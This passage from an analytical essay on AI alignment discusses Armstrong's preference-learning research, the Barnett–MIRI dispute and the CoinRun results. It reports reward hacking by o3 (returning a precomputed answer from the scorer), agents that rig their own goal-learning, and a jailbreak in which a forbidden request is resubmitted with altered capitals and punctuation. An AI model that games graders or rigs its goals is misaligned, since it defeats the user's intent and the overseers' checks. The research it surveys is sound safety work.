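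Højmark and colleagues, from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, did so in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. They taught each version that the grader scoring its work favored one thing, while its users or developers favored another. Later versions did what the grader favored more than earlier ones did.

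The researchers cleverly told the model what each side wanted, so a failure to understand people is a poor explanation for the result. The experiment is evidence about the direction in which this kind of training pushes a model, but weaker evidence about the models that companies release, which do get safety training. Goertzel proposed in 2015 that people use weaker AI systems to find out when a machine that seems cooperative turns against its makers, and this experiment is a modest step toward that.

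The evaluation group METR had already seen something similar in ordinary testing. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes models that scored well by cheating instead of doing the task. In one case, o3 was supposed to make a program faster, but it instead found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned that. METR caught o3 cheating in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1 per cent of its attempts at a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR also asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, and o3's answer was no each time.

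That is hard to reconcile with the hope that a clever enough machine will do what people mean. The failures were small and METR noticed them, so they are weak evidence for the catastrophes in the book. But they show that a model can understand a request, recognise that it is not doing what was asked, and continue anyway.

### The dispute over what MIRI had claimed

GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, followed instructions sensibly and gave reasonable answers to moral questions. In a post that year, Barnett concluded that MIRI should now think making AI safe is easier than it had believed. He stressed that he was not accusing anyone at MIRI of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values. His post started a long argument about whether MIRI had expected behavior like GPT-4's.

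Barnett disputed a different claim, about specifying values. To do this, builders need a function that rates how good any outcome is, much as people would. A machine that understands people doesn't necessarily provide one, since it might lie or stay silent. But GPT-4 tells anyone who asks which outcomes are good and which are bad, and Barnett thought it did so nearly as well as an average person. Builders could therefore use a later version as the function. He left open whether anyone could get an AI to care about its judgements.

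He cited a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares to show that the institute had thought specification was hard. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for fictional AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. Soares said it was critical both to design a good process for learning values and to connect the machine correctly to what that process produces.

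Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is reliably putting anything into the machine's preferences, and that the complexity of wishes makes this harder. Barnett answered that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting. Another commenter argued that the real surprise was how early machines came to understand people, well before becoming superintelligent. Barnett also quotes an admission from MIRI's side that it had not expected such good language skills so soon.

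One commenter summed up Barnett's case as the claim that a very short program can now point to human values, because it only has to call GPT and ask what is good. Someone objected that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and that nobody would call that progress. Defenders of Barnett replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could be built into the AI.

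The defenders are right about the stranger, but a function can match an average person's judgement on ordinary questions and still give a top score to something terrible that nobody thought to ask about. A powerful optimiser would search for such cases. METR's scoring programs presumably worked well enough until a model started searching for ways around them.

Barnett has the stronger case on the history. MIRI's writers did present specifying a goal as a hard problem in its own right, alongside getting a machine to adopt it. But Yudkowsky is right that progress on the first problem does not solve the second.

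Armstrong's book mainly emphasizes the difficulty of specification. The publisher's description says that people must encode their whole system of values for the AI, "defining every ambiguous term, clarifying every edge case". Armstrong also treats the difficulty as one of communication when he remarks that programmers learn "to speak to an alien mind". He can't have meant that a powerful AI would be unable to understand people, because his AI predicts their moves and manipulates them. But the 2015 Goodreads reviewer complained that the book says too little about why an AI would care about the goals people give it. The slogan that AIs "will do what we say" presupposes their obedience. Barnett's criticism therefore applies more strongly to *Smarter Than Us* than to Yudkowsky, and o3's cheating is a failure of that obedience.

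## How did Armstrong try to solve the problem himself?

*Smarter Than Us* mostly assumes that builders will have to write human values into a machine. After it came out, Armstrong worked on having the machine learn them instead. He stayed at FHI, with a second affiliation at MIRI, and wrote papers, including *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), with researchers at the AI company DeepMind. In 2022 he co-founded a company to put his ideas into practice.

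A machine that learned what people care about by watching them would not need the endless list of rules from the burning building example. One method for this is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine tries to infer the reward function from a person's behaviour. This is difficult because people make mistakes. Someone who loses a game of chess was probably trying to win, but a machine that treated every result as intended would conclude that this person likes losing.

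### Why behaviour is not enough

To learn from an imperfect person, a machine has to work out both what the person wants and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing behaviour is not enough to tell the two apart. They represent what the person wants as a reward function, R. A planner, p, which includes the person's biases and mistakes, turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only that behaviour, p(R).

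They use a hand of poker as an example. Alice has strong cards and can either call, which will probably win her the money on the table, or fold and give it up. She calls. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | How Alice chooses | Reward for calling | Reward for folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants money and is rational | Picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| She wants to lose money and always does the opposite of what would help | Picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
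| She wants nothing and calls out of habit | Calls whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

A machine playing the next hand for Alice would try to win under the first row, try to lose under the second, and have no reason to do either under the third. Watching more hands would not help, because each explanation can also account for Alice folding a weak hand if the rewards for calling and folding are swapped or the habit is adjusted. The problem remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine can already predict everything the person will do in every situation, because any reward function fits any behaviour if one is free to choose the planner.

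When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure the silly explanations are among the simplest. The program for "Alice wants nothing" needs a description of what Alice does plus a short line saying that she does it regardless. Any other explanation must also reproduce what Alice does, so it can't be much shorter. The explanation in which she wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and always fails to get it, is only two minus signs longer than the one in which she is rational.

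The sensible explanation, by contrast, has to state which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to quantify this and hundreds of other biases. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person's answer can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the sensible explanation contains a lot of information that the behaviour doesn't, so it is probably far from the simplest. They label this last step a conjecture, which they argue for but don't prove.

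A critic on LessWrong replied that, by the same argument, physicists could not find the laws of nature. One could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty beginning and a single law that lists everything that happens afterwards, yet few people think this dooms the search for simple laws. The critic added that the sensible explanation of a person could be very complicated and still be the shortest one that generates their behavior. Armstrong answered that a couple of bits of extra information would rule out the silliest explanations, but slightly less silly ones would take their place. To rule out all of them, someone would more or less have to write in the right answer by hand.

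I think the critic is right that the conjecture needs a better argument. But the objection doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, because it is always almost as simple as the true one. Physicists don't have to choose between two theories that predict the same events, but the choice matters for a machine that acts on a reward function, because one version would have it help Alice and the other would have it ruin her.

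People judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as an error, and that these assumptions do not come from observation. They call them normative assumptions. One such assumption would be that someone who swears after losing a hand of cards did not mean to lose it. A machine needs some assumptions of this kind before it can learn anything about values from its data.

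### How much does this matter in practice?

Some of the assumptions are hard to dispute. For example, assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want is enough to rule out the reversed explanation. Stronger assumptions allow a machine to learn more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's choices become about as good as the best available, it can find out which action the learner prefers in each situation, but in general nothing else. If it assumes instead that the learner picks better options more often according to a fixed formula, it can estimate the whole reward function and put a limit on the error. Real people do not follow the formula, because they would need a perfect estimate of the value of every option.

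The companies that train language models make a similar simple assumption. They ask people to compare two answers and train the model towards the ones people choose. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that this treats choices as a sign of true preferences, and that researchers often regard biased raters as a fault in the data that better collection could fix. The assumption is probably good enough for most questions, but it works less well for flattery. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, they may really want agreement, or they may want the truth and have a weakness for being told they are right. More ratings will not settle which it is, and a model trained on them will learn to agree either way.

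So the theorem shows that part of what machines learn about human values depends on assumptions that people put in. Machines can still learn useful things about those values, and today's models plainly have. This supports part of the book's demand for philosophy, though a much smaller part than "nearly all" of it. The paper does not cite *Smarter Than Us*, but it offers a version of the book's claim about specification that holds even if machines get better at learning from examples.

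### Looking inside the person

Alice's poker hand also suggested a possible solution. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, she holds a full house, which only four tens could beat, and her opponent, Bob, is betting very confidently. If Alice wants money, she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above one half. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she estimates her chances from his manner and calls if they are below one half. The two goals are opposites here, but she calls in both cases, because the cards suggest that she will probably win and Bob's confidence suggests that he has the tens. Someone who could see which calculation she was doing would know what she wanted.

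Armstrong built a research programme on this idea in 2019. The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), which discusses his *Research Agenda v0.9*, describes the plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The machine does most of the inference about preferences, while people supply the assumptions and the method for combining those preferences. The result is a utility function that scores every possible state of the world by how much a particular person would want it.

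Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference is a person's comparison of two imagined situations that differ in one respect. Examples are "I wish I were rich rather than poor" and not wanting to walk down a dark alley for fear of a mugging. Armstrong openly makes the normative assumption that a person's preferences consist of these comparisons. He cites his result with Mindermann as the reason he needs such an assumption.

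Nobody has all their preferences in mind at once, so the machine would have to ask about them. Asking can create new preferences, so Armstrong would allow only short hypothetical questions that do not lead the person through a long story. He would also give less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants turned out to be conscious, because people's ordinary concepts may not apply in them.

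The machine then groups similar preferences and extends each group to situations the person has never considered. A fear of mugging might become a general dislike of violence and theft. Next it puts the preferences on a common scale and adds them up according to their strength. Suppose someone can spend Saturday working overtime or visiting a friend. If their wish for money has a strength of 3 and their wish for company has a strength of 2, the machine ranks overtime higher.

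But people also have preferences about their preferences, and Armstrong uses these to adjust the weights. If the same person wishes they cared less about money, the machine might cut that weight from 3 to 1.5, and the visit would then outweigh the money. Such wishes do not automatically override the preferences they are about, so a vague desire to be more conventional need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person. The machine can also correct preferences that rest on factual mistakes. If someone wants to date a certain person because they wrongly expect it to make them happy, the machine should serve the wish to be happy.

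Adding up preferences raises the question of how the parts of a good life combine, and the fragility of value depends on the answer. Armstrong usually adds, but he suggests that preferences about who one is may need something closer to taking the lowest score, so that a large gain in one cannot make up for the loss of another. He also hopes that broad preferences will prevent disasters. If someone's narrower preferences somehow added up to favour killing everyone, the sum would also include that person's strong preference against it.

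*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the basis of any such plan, arguing that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values and that some values may have no common scale for comparing them. Armstrong accepts that human preferences are very far from a utility function. He wants one anyway because he expects it to stay stable when a machine modifies itself, whereas a looser set of preferences might drift. This is a reason to want a utility function, but it does not show that turning a person's values into one will preserve them.

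Armstrong acknowledges gaps in the plan. To use it, a machine must find the things in a person's brain that stand for "I" or "rich", and nobody knows how to do that in general. A reader asked how the machine would extend a preference for pleasant conscious experiences without knowing which physical systems are conscious. Armstrong replied that this was part of the same unsolved problem and agreed that standard machine learning could not solve it. Consciousness, the book's example of a value that builders might misdefine, was therefore still a problem five years later. The plan also leaves open how to combine different people's values, and it has difficulty with moral growth because a bigot's utility function would be bigoted.

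People also tend to reject values that someone else tells them they hold. Armstrong suggests involving them in the process, and even considers letting the AI subtly shift their preferences towards the result if it seems safe. This is uncomfortable in a plan meant to protect those preferences. He put the chance that this route could lead to a safe AI at a little over 10 per cent, and the chance that some of the ideas would help other approaches at 95 per cent. He also tried the method on an imaginary agent with contradictory wishes in *Full toy model for preference learning*, and came to think there might be a cleaner way to combine such wishes.

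### Learning a goal while pursuing it

Armstrong warned in the book that an AI might change people's preferences to make its goal easier to reach. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses a closely related problem, though it does not cite the book. It considers an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it. If the agent's actions affect what it learns, it can gain by steering itself towards an easy goal.

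Armstrong and his coauthors imagine a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. If the goal turns out to be banking, the child can score 10, but if it turns out to be medicine, only 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so a child who wants a high score asks the mother. Even if asking her loses the child one point whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. The child has then given up a point for certain, whichever career one takes to be right, in order to choose the answer to the question.

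The researchers tested this in a simulated world of twelve squares. An agent could collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and could visit either parent to learn its goal. Each step cost 0.1. They counted the mother's answer as correct and compared the ordinary learner with an agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its true reward | Reward of the comparison agent |
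|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, though it can predict her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Visits nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying. Until the agent asks, its goal counts as half banking and half medicine, so it values the money at about 5. It can predict that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking.

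Armstrong and Leike's group define two conditions for a learning process. A process is *unriggable* if nothing the agent does can change, on average, the goal it will end up with. This stops the agent from taking actions that are certain to lose it reward, as the child does, but it still permits some cheating. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals but not the sides, so that its goal becomes for the other side to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

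The stronger condition, *uninfluenceable*, rules this out. It requires that facts outside the agent's control settle the goal, so the agent can only discover them. In the last row of the table, the parents agree, so asking either one only reveals which world the agent is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The reverse holds, as far as average goals are concerned, if the set of possible worlds is large enough.

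A general way to make a process uninfluenceable is to base the agent's goal on what would have happened if nobody had switched it on. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone writes on a note an hour from now. The agent can write the note itself. Forging the note achieves nothing if the agent must instead maximise the reward that someone *would have* written had it never been switched on, because a forgery is no evidence of what that reward would have been. The comparison agent in the experiment works on the same principle.

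Armstrong and colleagues admit that a process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable", so builders who want to avoid rigging must settle a great deal in advance, including how to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" for the machine. But the best reason for thinking that builders need not finish the philosophy first was that they could keep correcting the machine. Builders seem to face a trade-off between a machine that they can correct, which may then try to influence the corrections, and one with a fixed source of goals that they must get right at the start. Armstrong and colleagues hoped that later work would find a compromise. Their experiments are tiny, and the agent in them knows exactly how its actions affect its goal, so the results show that the incentive exists but not how strong it is in large systems.

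### Aligned AI and the coin

Armstrong left FHI for Aligned AI, an Oxford company he founded with Rebecca Gorman. According to the EA Forum's *Aligned AI*, it launched in February 2022 as a benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose) to reduce the risk of human extinction or lasting ruin from AI. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, Armstrong said the company planned to develop solutions that work at scale and pass them on to whoever was building powerful AI. AXRP introduced him as the firm's "head boffin" in its 2022 interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*.

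The company's main idea is concept extrapolation, which means extending a goal correctly to situations where the cues a machine learned from no longer occur together. A standard test comes from the computer game CoinRun. Langosco, Koch and colleagues used the game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to study agents that remain skilful in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. In training, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. The test levels put the coin in random places.

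Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 new ones with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent achieved by a crude program that just keeps moving and jumping to the right. The trained agent had learned to go right and picked up coins that happened to be in the way. In one level it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

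Aligned AI's own agent, ACE, had the same kind of training and then explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. It compared these levels with its training data and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to going right and getting the coin. A cautious version pursued the average of the two and got the coin in 65.42 per cent of levels. In the other version, a person could look at one picture for each goal and pick the right one. After this choice and some further practice, ACE got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. The paper calls this a more than fourfold improvement, but that compares gains over the crude program, 16.20 points against 3.63. The share of levels in which the agent got the coin rose by about a fifth.

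ACE seems to have learned the intended goal, and its behaviour is better evidence of this than the headline figure, because it turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent stayed at the wall. But ACE also practised on the new kind of level, which the standard agent never did, and that may explain some of the gain. The method is proprietary and the paper does not explain how it works, so the result is hard for others to check. Fortune (2023) reported that Armstrong saw good progress with half as many example levels and that the company hoped eventually to need none.

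The CoinRun result fits the earlier theory, because a person had to choose the coin as the goal. Both goals fitted the training data perfectly, and going right was the simpler one, so neither more training levels nor Occam's razor would have identified the coin. The company reported a similar result with pictures in which every smiling face had a red bar under it and every frowning face a blue one. ACE separated the expressions from the colours, although colour is much easier to learn. That is some progress on Yudkowsky's worry about a machine that learns the wrong idea of a smile. But a game with two candidate goals is an easy case, because a person can glance at two pictures and know the answer. A powerful machine in an unfamiliar world might have thousands of candidate goals, some of which differ only in consequences that nobody can imagine.

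The company has since worked on language models too. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) studied how to screen requests for a trick in which someone submits many slightly altered versions of a forbidden request, with odd capitals or punctuation, until the model answers one.
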